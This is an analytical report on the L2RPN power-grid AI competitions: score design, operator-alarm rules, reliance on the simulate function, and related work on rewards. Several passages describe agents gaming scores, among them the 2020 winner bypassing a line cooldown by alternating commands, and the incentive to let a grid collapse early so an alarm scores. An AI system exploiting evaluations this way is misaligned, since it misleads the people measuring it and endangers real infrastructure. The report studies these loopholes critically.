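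A reward for survival gives little information about which of 2,000 decisions were good or bad. The team therefore used evolution strategies, a training method that needs only one total reward per scenario. It makes many copies of the network with small random changes, runs each copy through whole scenarios, and shifts the network toward the changes that did best. Each round took 10,000 scenarios and about an hour on 500 processors.

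The organizers used a similar reward two years later, when they trained an example agent for the 2022 contest (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022, *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*). The agent's only reward, given when a scenario ended, was the share of steps it had survived. It could only reconnect lines, use batteries and reduce the output of wind and solar plants, and it scored 26.80 on the test scenarios.

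Training both agents on survival was not an exploit of the simulator. Real operators care far more about avoiding a blackout than about small savings, and the score reflected that. But contestants had little reason to find out whether their agents could run a grid economically, and the results provide almost no evidence of whether they could.

### What the prices encouraged

Topology actions were practically free. *Learning to Run a Power Network in a sustainable world* (Marot, 2020), a slide presentation for contestants, lists switching at $0 but puts a price on redispatch. For example, shifting 50 MW between power plants for one hour at €40 per MWh would cost 2 × 50 × 40 = €4,000. An hour of blackout on a grid consuming 2,000 MW would cost more than €80,000.

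With these prices, an agent should try switching first, pay for redispatch when that isn't enough, and never risk a blackout to save money. The leading agents broadly did this. Four of the top five teams in the contest with line attacks combined topology actions with redispatch, and so did three of the top five in the contest with changing shares of renewables. Marot and colleagues think redispatch was probably necessary in the hardest weeks. But the second-placed agent in the renewables contest was a simple program that tried a fixed list of 200 topology actions.

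The low price of switching was partly a research decision. Zhou and colleagues say it was meant to encourage agents to explore topology, and Marot's slides list cheap, underused topology controls as one of two things the contest should investigate. Real grid companies also prefer switching to redispatch where it works, so the prices pushed agents in a sensible direction. But setting the price to zero gave an agent no reason to choose one switching action over five that worked equally well.

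Marot's slides describe how the winning agent in the first 2020 contest used free switching. It disconnected one end of an overloaded line before the simulator could do so automatically, which kept the line available. To get around the cooldown, it alternated between the different ways Grid2Op lets an agent connect and disconnect a line. Marot calls this strategy "smart but risky".

Bypassing the cooldown looks much more like a simulator exploit than disconnecting the line early does, because real equipment would not recover sooner if the next command took a different form. Nobody seems to have closed this loophole and rerun the agent, so it is unclear how much of the score depended on it.

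### Renewable energy and the score

Serré and colleagues applied the 2022 contest's preference for renewable energy over fossil fuels when they generated the scenarios. Their software favored wind and solar plants, so fossil fuels supplied less than 3 percent of the electricity before any agent took an action. The score consisted of energy losses, operating costs and blackouts. The contest is nevertheless sometimes described as steering agents toward renewable energy through its scoring. Van der Sar and colleagues, for example, write that it favored renewable generators and penalized fossil fuels for this purpose.

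RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.l2rpn_wcci_2022_scores* confirms that the 2022 score used the 2020 scale unchanged, so it would share the apparent error in calculating losses. The main change was to the charge for using batteries. RTE set a flat €10 for every MWh going into or out of a battery, while the earlier formula would have charged the market price. At a market price of €40 per MWh, moving 10 MWh through a battery would have cost €400 under the earlier formula but cost €100 under the new one. This made batteries attractive whenever electricity was expensive.

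The scoring rules also penalized agents for wasting wind and solar power. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.l2RPNSandBoxScore*, which contains the underlying cost formula, charges an agent the market price for energy lost when it reduces a wind farm's output. A change of one MWh at a conventional power plant costs the same, so the formula discouraged waste in general and gave no special credit for clean energy.

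The Paris Region contest of 2023 was the first to score the use of renewable energy separately. Its scoring program, RTE (2023), weights operating cost at 60 percent, warnings to the human operator at 25 percent and the use of renewables at 15 percent. Ten more points for renewables would therefore raise the total by 1.5 points, the same as 2.5 more points for operating cost.

It is hard to tell whether the new renewable score changed the agents. Van der Sar and colleagues report that the Artelys agent handled redispatch much like an earlier agent, preferring actions that do not limit renewable sources. That preference fits the new score, but the older penalty for wasted wind and solar power would also have encouraged it. The 2023 contest also changed several other things, and no one appears to have trained the same agent with and without the renewable score.

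### Why the organizers kept the score simple

According to CodaLab, the organizers used the 2020 scale because raw costs ran into billions, and few people can see at a glance that 33,025,056 is worse than 33,025,053. For simplicity, they knowingly left out a blackout's further damage to the economy and a real grid's eventual restart, while trying to keep most of the realism. Marot and colleagues later found the scores easier to interpret than those of earlier contests. Contestants could see how their agent had done in each week, and the organizers could compare results between the two tracks.

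Keeping the score simple also protected the main goal of avoiding blackouts. Serré and colleagues point out that an agent that finishes a scenario always beats one that doesn't, however cheaply the other operated. A score with many equally weighted parts might have let an agent offset a blackout with low costs elsewhere.

The organizers did not expect contestants to train on the score. In a note in the program that computes the cost, RTE warns that the cost must not be used as a reward, because lower is better and it has no fixed scale. Grid2Op also let contestants train on several objectives at once, but no one in the 2020 contest did. Because the focus on survival had left little room for efficiency, Marot and colleagues suggested that future contests could combine the two differently. Scores became more complicated starting with the 2021 contest, in which warnings to the operator made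 up 30 percent of the score, according to Marot.

### Simple and complex rewards in cyber defense

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) tested whether a simple reward also produces better agents for defending simulated computer networks. In that field, simulator designers usually supply a detailed reward, and researchers and competitions use that same reward to train and rank agents.

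The team used two simulators. In Yawning Titan, an attacker spreads along a chain of 2 to 50 computers, and the defending agent can scan the network, restore a computer or, in some experiments, place a decoy. MiniCAGE is a faster version of the simulator from the second CAGE challenge, a public competition in network defense. It has 13 computers in three subnetworks and 145 possible actions. The attacker tries to reach and disrupt an operational server.

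Some rewards were dense and gave the agent detailed feedback at almost every step, while others were sparse and gave feedback only under a few clear conditions. Because each group of agents had trained on a different reward, ranking them by reward would have been unfair. Bates and colleagues therefore counted the computers under the attacker's control, which they call the ground truth. They counted both during and at the end of each step and took the higher number, because an ordinary reward misses a computer that the attacker takes over and the defender restores within the same step.

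For each reward and setting, the team trained 25 agents and tested each over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. These results are for agents trained with PPO. Lower numbers are better. The Yawning Titan averages cover all network sizes and include decoys.

| Reward | Rule in Yawning Titan | Compromised computers, Yawning Titan | Compromised computers, MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no computer is compromised | 2.69 | 1.29 |
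| Sparse positive and negative | as above, and −1 if all are compromised | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if all are compromised | 10.29 | 2.77 |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised computer | 6.29 | not tested |
| Complex dense | as above, plus penalties for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 |

In MiniCAGE, the positive rewards also required the attacker to be confined to the ordinary users' subnetwork, and the negative rewards applied when the attacker disrupted the server. MiniCAGE's complex reward was the competition's standard reward.

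In the Yawning Titan experiments, the two sparse rewards with a positive part clearly worked best. On the network of 50 computers, with the attacker always moving first, all 25 agents trained on each of these rewards learned the best possible defense, which holds the attacker to an average of 0.90 computers. None of the agents trained on dense rewards did, and they lost 10 to 13 computers on average. The dense negative reward was hard to learn from even though it is almost identical to the ground-truth measure.

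The sparse negative reward did worst. As an agent improves, the attacker takes over the whole network less often, so the agent receives less feedback. The 2019 L2RPN score similarly gave agents little feedback during overloads.

Much of the agents' skill also depended on the order of turns. When Bates and colleagues randomized who moved first on the largest network, the attacker held an average of 18 computers against agents trained with the best sparse reward and 31 against those trained with the complex dense one. Real attackers don't take turns, so the random order is the more relevant test, though still a simplification.

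The MiniCAGE results are much less one-sided. The sparse positive reward led only narrowly, 1.29 to 1.41, and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap slightly. In the worst 5 percent of cases, agents trained with it lost an average of 3.11 computers, compared with 2.02 for the standard reward. This does not fit the paper's general conclusion that sparse rewards produce agents with lower risk.

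The attacker also disrupted the operational server more often against agents trained with the sparse positive reward, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03 under the standard reward. But it gained high-level privileges in the server's subnetwork less often, 0.33 times per episode compared with 8.12. The ground-truth measure treats all computers alike, so it can't be used to decide which result matters more. A company that depended on that one server might well prefer the standard reward.

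Restoring a computer interrupts normal work, so the standard CAGE reward penalizes it. Agents trained with the sparse rewards had no such penalty, yet they restored computers less often than agents trained with the standard reward. A clear goal alone may therefore be enough for an agent to learn restraint, but the unpenalized switching in L2RPN shows that designers can't count on it.

Bates and colleagues, who do not claim that sparse rewards are always better, think theirs worked partly because every episode began with the network safe or nearly safe, so even an untrained agent collected some reward and could learn to keep collecting it. Most L2RPN scenarios also begin with a working grid, which may help explain why rewarding survival time was enough to train the 2020 winner.

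## Scoring an agent for warning the human operator

The best agents of 2020 caused blackouts far too often for a grid company to let them work alone. *Learning to run a power network with trust*, the organizers' account of the 2021 contest, assumes that human operators will stay in charge for the foreseeable future. An imperfect agent could still help them if they knew when to take over. Without warnings, they would either have to watch it constantly, which may be more than people can manage, or lose track of the grid and be unprepared when the agent failed. RTE's researchers had already proposed an AI assistant for operators in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), which compares the strengths of people and AI and gives guidelines for developing and testing such an assistant.

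The 2021 contest drew 100 participants. Agents still ran the 36-substation grid by themselves while an opponent cut lines, but they could now send alarms to an imaginary operator.

### The 2021 alarm rule

In each alarm, the agent specifies which of the grid's three regions it expects trouble in. An alarm uses one point of the operator's "attention budget", which holds at most three points and refills at 1.5 points a day. Refilling one point therefore takes 16 hours, and the agent cannot send an alarm when less than one point remains.

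The timing of an alarm matters only if the grid later blacks out. The organizers chose 35 minutes as the ideal lead time, so that an operator could study the problem before acting. They considered 10 minutes too late to be useful and more than an hour too unselective. Between those limits, an alarm sent *m* minutes before the blackout earns

alarm score = 100 × (1 − ((m − 35) / 25)²) × F

where F is 1 if the alarm named the region where the failure began and about 0.67 if it did not. The organizers' paper prints the formula without the square, but the results it reports fit the squared version, which also appears in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*. If an agent sends several valid alarms, the best one counts. A blackout without a valid alarm scores −200, and a week without a blackout scores 100, however many alarms the agent sent.

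In an invented example, an agent starts the day with a full budget of 3. The opponent cuts a line, and the agent sends alarms at 8:00 and 8:30 before it gets the grid under control, which leaves about 1 point. By 17:20 the budget has recovered to 1.6, and the agent sends another alarm that names the north. At 18:00 the grid blacks out, starting in the east. The last alarm came 40 minutes ahead and named the wrong region, so it earns 100 × (1 − (5/25)²) × 0.67 = 64. Alarms count for 30 percent of the total, so if the operation score for the week is 40, the total is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 64 = 47.2.

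| What happens | Operation score | Alarm score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 17:20, right region | 40 | 96 | 56.8 |
| Alarm at 17:20, wrong region | 40 | 64 | 47.2 |
| Alarm at 17:45, wrong region | 40 | 24 | 35.2 |
| No alarm, because a false one at noon used up the budget | 40 | −200 | −32.0 |
| No blackout | 80 | 100 | 86.0 |

Sending even a poor alarm inside the window is worth 67 points more than sending none. Naming the right region adds only about 10.

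### What the rule rewarded

| Agent | Total | Operation | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
| SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| maze-rl | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

The agents rank in the same order on alarms as on operation, partly because both scores reward avoiding blackouts. An agent earns full marks for alarms in every week without a blackout.

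Sending no alarms could still hurt an agent's total score. The two leading agents each finished 16 of the 24 test weeks. An agent that did so without sending any alarms would have an alarm score of zero, because 16 scores of 100 for the finished weeks would cancel out eight scores of −200 for the others. With an alarm score of zero, xd_silly's total would have been 41.9, lower than maze-rl's.

The agent xd_silly sent a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts and SupremaciaChina before four of its eight, with lead times of 15 to 45 minutes. The week-by-week results imply alarm scores of about 55 and 41, somewhat higher than those on the leaderboard, so they may come from a separate run. Judging by the points earned, only one of the nine valid alarms got full credit for naming the right region, whereas random guessing would have got about three right. Some of the other eight may have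 named several regions rather than the wrong one, because RTE's code gives no credit for location to an alarm that names more than one.

For six of the seven remaining blackouts, the alarm came only 10 minutes beforehand, often just after an attack on a high-voltage line. Overloaded lines disconnect so quickly that an agent that waits for an overload may warn too late.

The budget made indiscriminate alarms of little use. An agent that sent 1.5 alarms a day on a fixed timetable would have a valid alarm in place for only about one blackout in 20. The organizers also made the attacks less regular than in 2020, when the opponent attacked exactly once a day for four hours. In 2021 it attacked once a day on average, at random times, for two to eight hours.

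But an agent could send many unnecessary alarms and still score well. On average, xd_silly sent 0.63 a day and SupremaciaChina 0.78. Over the days each kept the grid running, that comes to about 80 alarms for xd_silly, which correctly announced five blackouts, and about 105 for SupremaciaChina, which correctly announced four. Some of the other alarms probably pointed to real dangers that the agent then averted. The score did not distinguish these from false alarms, and neither kind lowered it in a week without a blackout. Sending fewer alarms helped only by saving budget for later. SupremaciaChina had less than one point of budget left 10 percent of the time, and xd_silly 1.5 percent of the time.

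A perfectly announced blackout earns the same alarm score as no blackout, so a bad agent that fails in obvious ways can do well on alarms. The organizers showed this with a program that never acted on the grid and sent an alarm whenever one line was out and another was overloaded. It sent valid alarms in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios. An expert program that tried to fix problems used the same alarm rule and sent valid alarms in only 10. It often solved the problem after warning about it, and then lacked the budget for a later alarm. When the rule also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent could attack, the figures rose to 21 and 13.

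The operation score still used the 2020 scale, as RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.icaps_2021_scores* confirms, so doing nothing earned 0 for operation. With perfect alarms, a do-nothing agent could have scored 30 in total and taken fifth place from lujixiang. None of the top five submitted such an agent, as their operation scores show.

In theory, an agent could also gain by deliberately letting the grid collapse soon after an alarm. In one January test week, SupremaciaChina sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, ran out of budget, and scored −200. If the grid had collapsed 40 minutes sooner, the same alarm would have earned at least 67. That would have raised the week's total by about 80 points, far more than the agent could have lost on operation. An agent that let the grid collapse early for this reason would be exploiting the simulator in the strict sense, since no grid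 company wants an earlier blackout.

The organizers looked for such behavior in the weeks that the two leading agents failed, and found none. Both agents decided on alarms largely separately from actions, so they probably had no way to learn it. The reward that RTE published for training also gives the minimum if no line tripped before the blackout, so an agent could not gain by simply cutting off a customer. It would have to let an overload continue until a line tripped.

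### How the top three teams built their alarms

The winner, xd_silly, sent an alarm only if it found no sequence of actions that would relieve an existing overload. It searched sequences of up to four switching actions, using a neural network to quickly estimate how they would change the spare capacity on each line, and then checked the best candidates in the simulator. The search did not account for new attacks or unexpected changes in consumption. After sending an alarm, the agent waited at least three steps before sending another.

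According to van der Sar and colleagues, SupremaciaChina chose its actions greedily from a list of 208. Its alarm rules checked for overloads and disconnected lines and kept alarms at least five steps apart. The team also trained a model to estimate how appropriate an alarm would be at a given moment, and the agent could send one when the estimate exceeded 70 percent. Combining the model with the rules raised the alarm score by a few points on practice scenarios.

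The third-placed team, maze-rl, adapted the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. Its agent searched a tree of possible actions and their consequences, which it also used to spot critical situations early. Its alarm score of 29.61 was slightly below SupremaciaChina's, so this gave it no visible advantage in warning.

In two of the test weeks, luck rather than foresight may explain why the leading agents' last alarms were well timed. The organizers point out that both agents had run out of budget and would probably have sent more alarms if they could.

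### The 2023 alert rule

In the Paris Region contest, agents raised alerts about individual lines. An alert meant that the agent did not expect to keep the grid running if it lost that line. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* contains a version of the rule for training agents. It considers alerts only when the opponent attacks a line, and uses these default values:

| Next hour after the attack | Alert before the attack | No alert |
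|---|---|---|
| Grid survives | −1 | +1 |
| Blackout | +2 | −10 |

The official score may have used values other than these. With the values given here, if the chance of a blackout after an attack is *p*, an alert earns 3p − 1 on average and silence earns 1 − 11p, so alerting is better when *p* exceeds one in seven. An operator would therefore have to accept many alerts about failures that the agent survives.

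Unlike in 2021, an agent loses points for a false alert even if the week ends well. Alerts about lines that the opponent never attacks still carry no penalty, although a real operator would have to read them. An agent scores more for a blackout it warned about than for surviving without an alert, but it gains nothing by giving up, because an agent that completes the week receives a bonus of 1 and can score more from later attacks.

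RTE also supplied an example agent that simulates the loss of each attackable line and raises alerts about the worst cases. Operators make a similar check for N-1 security, but the agent uses the result to warn them rather than to make the grid safer.

Artelys published the scores of the top three entries:

| Entry | Total | Operation | Renewables | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 |
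| Second | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 |
| Third | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

Artelys reported these figures itself, and its first place is disputed. A blog post, *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory*, also claims a win. Applying the official weights reproduces the totals in the table, so the figures are at least consistent with one another.

If they are right, the alerts decided the contest. Artelys scored slightly below the second entry on operation and well below it on renewables, which lowered its total by 2.2 points relative to that entry, but its higher assistant score added 3.0 points. The three operation scores lie within 2.5 points of one another, so Artelys's 12-point lead on the assistant score is hard to attribute to better control of the grid. This is better evidence than the 2021 results that predicting one's own failures is a separate skill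 from controlling the grid, though it rests on three entries. Artelys describes how its agent chose switching and redispatch, but not how it decided when to raise an alert. The contest's additional test on a second simulator left out the assistant score, so we don't know whether the alerts would have remained accurate there.

### The missing human

No human operator took part in the scoring of either contest. The organizers of the 2021 contest based their design on a "trust equation" from the book *The Trusted Advisor*, which lists credibility, reliability and intimacy as conditions for trust. Marot (2022), in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*, explains that the attention budget represents intimacy, the quality of the relationship over time. The organizers' idea was that relevant warnings improve this relationship and irrelevant ones damage it. But in the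 contest every alarm took one point from the budget, whether it was right or wrong, so the accuracy of an agent's past alarms did not affect how much budget it had left.

The budget also refilled at the same rate day and night, regardless of how busy an operator would have been with maintenance or other alarms. The organizers set the ideal lead time of 35 minutes themselves and said later contests might adjust it.

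An alarm had no effect on the grid, and the agent carried on alone until the blackout. The score could therefore measure whether a warning came at the right time, but not whether an operator could have used it to prevent the blackout. It is especially doubtful that an operator could have done so after a long series of switching actions like the one SupremaciaChina took before its January blackout, when the grid no longer resembled its usual layout. The contest also could not test whether operators would become less watchful while the agent was silent. The best agent gave no usable warning before three of its eight blackouts, and an operator who relied on its alarms would have had 10 minutes to react.

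The organizers knew that good performance doesn't guarantee good teamwork. They cite a study in which MIT researchers found that advanced AI agents were frustrating teammates. The researchers recommended measuring people's own sense of trust and teamwork, but the contest had no such measure.

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 people deal with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with an AI system that recommended what to do and some without. They used questionnaires, eye tracking, smartwatches and records of participants' actions, and report that the system reduced perceived workload and improved awareness of the situation in the scenarios they tested. They also describe an earlier experiment with 32 graduate students, in which a support system for nuclear plants cut errors and decision time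 by 25 percent each.

These results suggest that advice can help people in a control room. But the participants were in control from the start, so the results don't show whether people respond well to an agent that runs the system itself and asks for help shortly before it fails. Measurements like those of Abbas and colleagues could still replace the fixed attention budget with data on how much attention an alarm takes. AI4REALNET (2026), the European project whose members include RTE and the grid company TenneT, lists testing with humans in the loop among its aims.

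## What agents gain from access to the simulator

The Baidu agent that won the second 2020 contest simulated its candidate actions before choosing one. Marot and colleagues found that all of the top ten teams in both tracks used Grid2Op's "simulate" function in this way, including the teams with learned agents. A good score therefore depends on both the agent and the simulator, and the agent's contribution can be surprisingly small.

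### What the function does

At any step, an agent can pass a possible action to Grid2Op's simulate function. The function applies the action to a forecast of the grid five minutes ahead, solves the power-flow equations and returns the loading of every line. The contest scenario does not change until the agent submits an action, so the agent can reject a simulated action and try another.

The forecast isn't perfect. For the 2019 contest, which ran on an earlier platform with a similar function, Marot and colleagues added random errors of 5 percent to the next step's production and consumption. Agents also cannot foresee an attack by the opponent. Zhou and colleagues point out that the function predicts only one step ahead and that its prediction may differ from what happens.

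Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* lists further tools for looking ahead. One is an entire practice environment built from forecasts. Another, called Simulator, lets an agent test a sequence of actions, but it ignores cooldowns, the opponent and the automatic disconnection of overloaded lines. Grid2Op's documentation compares Simulator to the tools operators have in control rooms.

### Cutting 70,000 actions to a few hundred

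An agent cannot test every action at every step, because there are too many ways to regroup a substation. If a substation has *n* connections, of which *m* lead to power plants, consumers or batteries rather than lines, van der Sar and colleagues give the number of usable configurations as

2ⁿ⁻¹ − (2ᵐ − 1)

Each of a substation's n connections can go to either of two busbars, which gives 2ⁿ combinations, but half of these are mirror images of the others. Configurations that would leave a plant or consumer on a busbar without any line are also excluded. A substation with three lines, one plant and one consumer has 16 distinct combinations, of which three are excluded, leaving 13 configurations. With 14 lines instead of three, it would have 32,765 configurations. A few large substations can therefore account for most of the 70,000 actions.

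Most of the leading teams dealt with this in a similar way:

1. Before the contest, a program runs through many practice scenarios. Whenever the grid is in trouble, it simulates every action and records the one that works best. The team keeps the actions that come up most often.
2. The team trains a neural network to rank the remaining actions according to the state of the grid.
3. During the contest, the agent waits until a line reaches its activation threshold. It then simulates the few actions that the network ranks highest.
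4. The agent discards any action that breaks a rule or causes a blackout, and plays the one that leaves the lowest maximum line loading.

Suppose a line has a loading of 1.06. Action A would bring it down to 0.85 but push a neighboring line to 0.98. Action B would bring it down only to 0.93 but leave every other line below that. The agent chooses B because the most heavily loaded line would then be at 0.93 instead of 0.98.

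In 2020, every team shortened its list of possible actions to at most 1,000. Huawei's agent, binbinchen, kept 208. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the shortened lists for the two larger test grids generally contained between 0.3 and 2.8 percent of the possible substation actions. In 2021, the team behind maze-rl kept all the actions to avoid losing useful ones, and came third. The next year it cut the list from 72,958 actions to 2,000 and won.

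The program in the first step judges each action by its immediate effect, so the shortened list may leave out actions that help only in combination with others. The list is also specific to one grid. In 2021, when the contest used the same 36 substations as the year before, the second-placed team reused Huawei's 208 actions. A grid company could not reuse such a list, but it could repeat the search on a model of its own grid.

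### How little learning it takes

Some teams did not use a neural network. In the 2020 track with changing shares of renewables, a hand-written program that simulated a fixed, ordered list of 200 actions came second with 49.32 points, behind Baidu's agent with 51.06. Marot and colleagues concluded that this result limits how much added value can be credited to machine learning.

Learning mattered more in the track with line attacks. A similar hand-written program came fifth there with 41.38 points, almost 18 behind Baidu. Marot and colleagues report approximate scores for each stage of building Huawei's agent. The program that searched the short list scored 40 to 45, and a network trained to imitate it scored 40. Reinforcement learning then raised the network's score to nearly 50. Baidu's agent also gained about ten points in the last days of the contest, when the team introduced evolution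 strategies.

Two of the top three agents in 2022 used no learning. The second-placed team searched a list of 314 switching actions by brute force and used a standard optimization program for redispatch. It also tried reinforcement learning but got no better results. The third-placed agent did not regroup substations. According to van der Sar and colleagues, whenever the grid was in danger, it simulated 1,000 random combinations of line switching and redispatch and chose the one that lowered the maximum loading most.

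These programs still depended on a lot of computation. A list of 314 actions that have worked in practice scenarios contains knowledge about the grid, even though no neural network stores it. The random agent is more striking because it relied almost entirely on testing its guesses.

In *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues measured how much their winning 2022 agent's performance depended on simulation. They tested several versions on 52 scenarios held back from training, running each scenario with ten different random sequences of line attacks. The neural network and the brute-force search chose from the same 2,000 switching actions. Curtailment means reducing the output of wind and solar plants.

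| How the agent chose | Steps survived | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | 19.2% | 9 ms |
| Network's first choice, without simulation | 50.4% | 13 ms |
| Best of all 2,000 actions in simulation, without a network | 61.1% | 153 ms |
| Best of the network's top 25 in simulation | 65.3% | 34 ms |
| Redispatch and curtailment only | 74.5% | 31 ms |
| Search several moves ahead, with the true future | 76.9% | 1,714 ms |
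| Network's top 5 in simulation, combined with redispatch and curtailment | 82.1% | 53 ms |

Simulating 25 of the network's candidate actions before choosing one raised survival by 15 percentage points over using the network alone. Brute-force simulation without the network also beat the network alone. But combining the network with simulation required testing only one eightieth as many actions as brute force, and survival was 4 points higher. Dorfer and colleagues infer that the network had learned something about the later effects of actions, which a one-step search does not cover.

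Zhou and colleagues found something similar for Baidu's agent, which did about as well as earlier reinforcement learning methods when it could simulate only one candidate and improved steadily as the number grew. They then took agents trained with different numbers of candidates and let each choose from 100. Those trained with more candidates did better, so the extra searching during training had also taught the network to make better suggestions.

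Removing the simulate function gives a rough test of whether the winning 2022 agent was exploiting it. The switching agent that tested 25 candidates survived 46 points longer than an agent that did nothing, and without simulation it still survived 31 points longer. About two thirds of its advantage therefore came from the neural network, so it was not purely exploiting the simulator. It would still need a good forecast in a control room to keep the other third.

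Dorfer and colleagues used the version that knew the true future to estimate the best result that switching alone could achieve, and never entered it in the contest. The gap of almost 12 points between this version and the one that tested 25 candidates doesn't isolate the value of perfect forecasts, because the version that knew the future also searched further ahead.

### The agent that never simulated

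In 2019, LearningRL was the only leading agent that never called the simulate function during the test, which Marot and colleagues called "quite an achievement". The rival agent Lebron James combined a learned network with a prepared list of actions and checked them extensively in simulation.

LearningRL and Lebron James both finished the ten test scenarios, but LearningRL failed more than twice as often on the larger batch that the organizers ran later. The check may have helped Lebron James, but that agent also had a much wider choice of actions, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the check contributed. Simulation also took time. The organizers allowed 20 minutes of running time, ten times what an agent that did nothing would need, but the agents that relied most on simulation still had to cut their searches short.

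Van der Sar and colleagues describe LearningRL as the only agent that did not use the function, but their overview table also lists the winner of the first 2020 contest as not using it. In the contests without an opponent, an agent could apparently reach the top without testing its actions. Once lines began to fail unexpectedly, all of the top ten agents tested theirs.

### Solving a simulator or standing in for the real world

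Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) argue in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* that researchers use simulators for two purposes and often fail to say which. Some want to solve the simulator, which means finding the best policy for that particular software. An engineer might do this to assess the design of a planned wastewater plant. Others use the simulator as a proxy for a real system on which an agent would have to learn while in use.

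An agent whose purpose is only to solve a simulator can run many copies at once, jump to any state, and try several actions from the same state. A real plant allows none of this, because there is only one of it, nobody can rewind it, and every mistake has consequences. An experiment that uses these abilities is therefore a poor guide to how well the agent would learn on the real system.

The two purposes also call for different measurements. Someone who wants to solve a simulator can save the best policy found during training and ignore the failures. An agent that learns on the job should be measured by its average reward over the whole learning period, because its failures count. Even tuning an algorithm's settings takes advantage of the simulator, because the researcher can discard every trial that went badly.

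Vandergrift and colleagues demonstrate the problem with PQN, a recent form of Q-learning that usually trains on many simulators at once. They trained it on Asterix, a simplified arcade game, first with 128 parallel copies of the game and then with one, and repeated each experiment 30 times. With one copy and otherwise unchanged settings, the agent performed worse. Its performance recovered when it played longer between updates, so that each update used as much data as before, but it still learned much more slowly than with 128 copies.

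This result is expected because the comparison counts one move in all 128 copies as a single step, so the parallel version collects 128 times as much experience per step. But a practitioner who reads only that PQN is fast might choose it for a plant that has no copies. In another experiment, the researchers sometimes placed an agent near its goal during the first half of training. It still ended up with a better policy than an agent that never had this help. Someone who only wants to solve a simulator will get worse performance without such tricks.

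One objection is that researchers should use whatever gives the fastest progress and deal with the real world's restrictions later. Vandergrift and colleagues accept this strategy as long as papers state which parts of a method depend on the simulator. They also reject the view that exploiting a simulator is always bad research, because solving a simulator can be valuable in itself.

They do not discuss L2RPN, and they set aside the case most like it, in which a team trains an agent in a realistic simulator and then deploys it. Parallel training is reasonable for that purpose. Baidu's agent went through 10,000 scenarios in each round of training. If each scenario lasted a full week, one round would take 192 years on a single real grid. Contestants did not have to show that an agent could learn on a real grid, and the contest results do not establish whether one could.

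The simulate function differs because the finished agent continues to use it. Vandergrift and colleagues allow an agent in the proxy setting to plan with a model it has learned, but not with the simulator itself. The simulate function falls between the two, since it works from a forecast and does not reveal the true next state, but uses a ready-made and very accurate model of the grid. Whether that is fair depends on whether an operator would also have such a model.

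### Operators simulate too

Real grid operators also have simulators. Dorfer and colleagues note that grid companies routinely calculate power flows to check that the grid will stay secure, and have spent decades making the programs that do this fast and accurate. Marot and colleagues describe the method of the entrant Lebron James, in which a model suggests actions and a simulator checks them, as typical of how operators have always worked. This is a good answer to the charge that using the simulator is cheating, because forbidding it would make the contest less realistic.

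The comparison is weaker on the quality of the check, because a five-minute forecast with small random errors is an easy case. Real forecasts can be wrong in the same direction for hours, for example when a weather front arrives early, and a plan for the evening depends on many steps rather than one.

Agents in the contests also didn't have to cope with errors in the grid model. Until version 1.9.0, released in 2023, Grid2Op used the same model for the simulate function as for the contest scenario. If the function predicted that a line would carry 480 amperes under the forecast conditions, the line carried 480 amperes whenever those conditions occurred. A real operator's model may contain outdated line data or a switch recorded in the wrong position. An earlier release had added noisy measurements, and since 2023 researchers have been able to give the function a different grid or power-flow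 program. Nobody seems to have rerun the winning agents from 2020 to 2022 under such conditions, so we don't know how much a slightly wrong model would have lowered their scores.

National grids are also larger than the competition grids. An agent can test hundreds of actions on a grid of 118 substations, but this may not be practical on a national grid, especially if each test has to include the failure of every line. Van der Sar and colleagues write that simulation with current models takes so much computation that operators often rely on experience to solve problems in real time.

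The contest gave agents less time than a control room would. The brute-force search in the 2022 experiments took 153 milliseconds per step on average, about four times what the 2020 time limit would have allowed. At that speed, testing all 72,958 switching actions would take between five and six seconds per step on average, and the steps are five minutes apart. Dorfer and colleagues say that operators have between a few minutes and several hours to put a remedy in place. Agents used short action lists partly because of the contest's time limit, so a company with enough computers might not need to shorten them so much.

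Organizers can now control how much an agent relies on simulation. Grid2Op has optional limits on simulator calls per step and per scenario, an experimental call counter, and a mode in which an agent that takes too long does nothing for that step. A contest could use these tools to report scores with 0, 10 and 1,000 calls, which would show how much an agent's performance depends on the simulator.

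### Documented faults in the software

Using the simulate function as intended is different from exploiting a programming error. The Grid2Op release notes (2026) list many bug fixes since 2021, but no cases of a contestant profiting from a bug. The clearest documented case of an agent getting around the rules is still the one Marot described from the first 2020 contest, in which the winner alternated between different commands to avoid the cooldown.

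Several repairs concerned differences between the simulate function and the contest itself. In an early version of Grid2Op, the function did not check whether an action was legal, so an agent could see a promising result for something the rules would then refuse. This was a deliberate simplification. Other differences were errors:

- Around planned maintenance, the function sometimes behaved in unexpected ways (repaired in version 1.5.0).
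- It treated cooldowns differently from the contest (1.8.0).
- Reconnecting a line without naming a busbar could have a different effect in the function than in the contest (1.11.0).
- The result of one test could depend on earlier tests, if they involved reconnecting consumers or batteries (1.11.0).

Errors like these would usually hurt an agent, because it would choose actions on the basis of wrong predictions.

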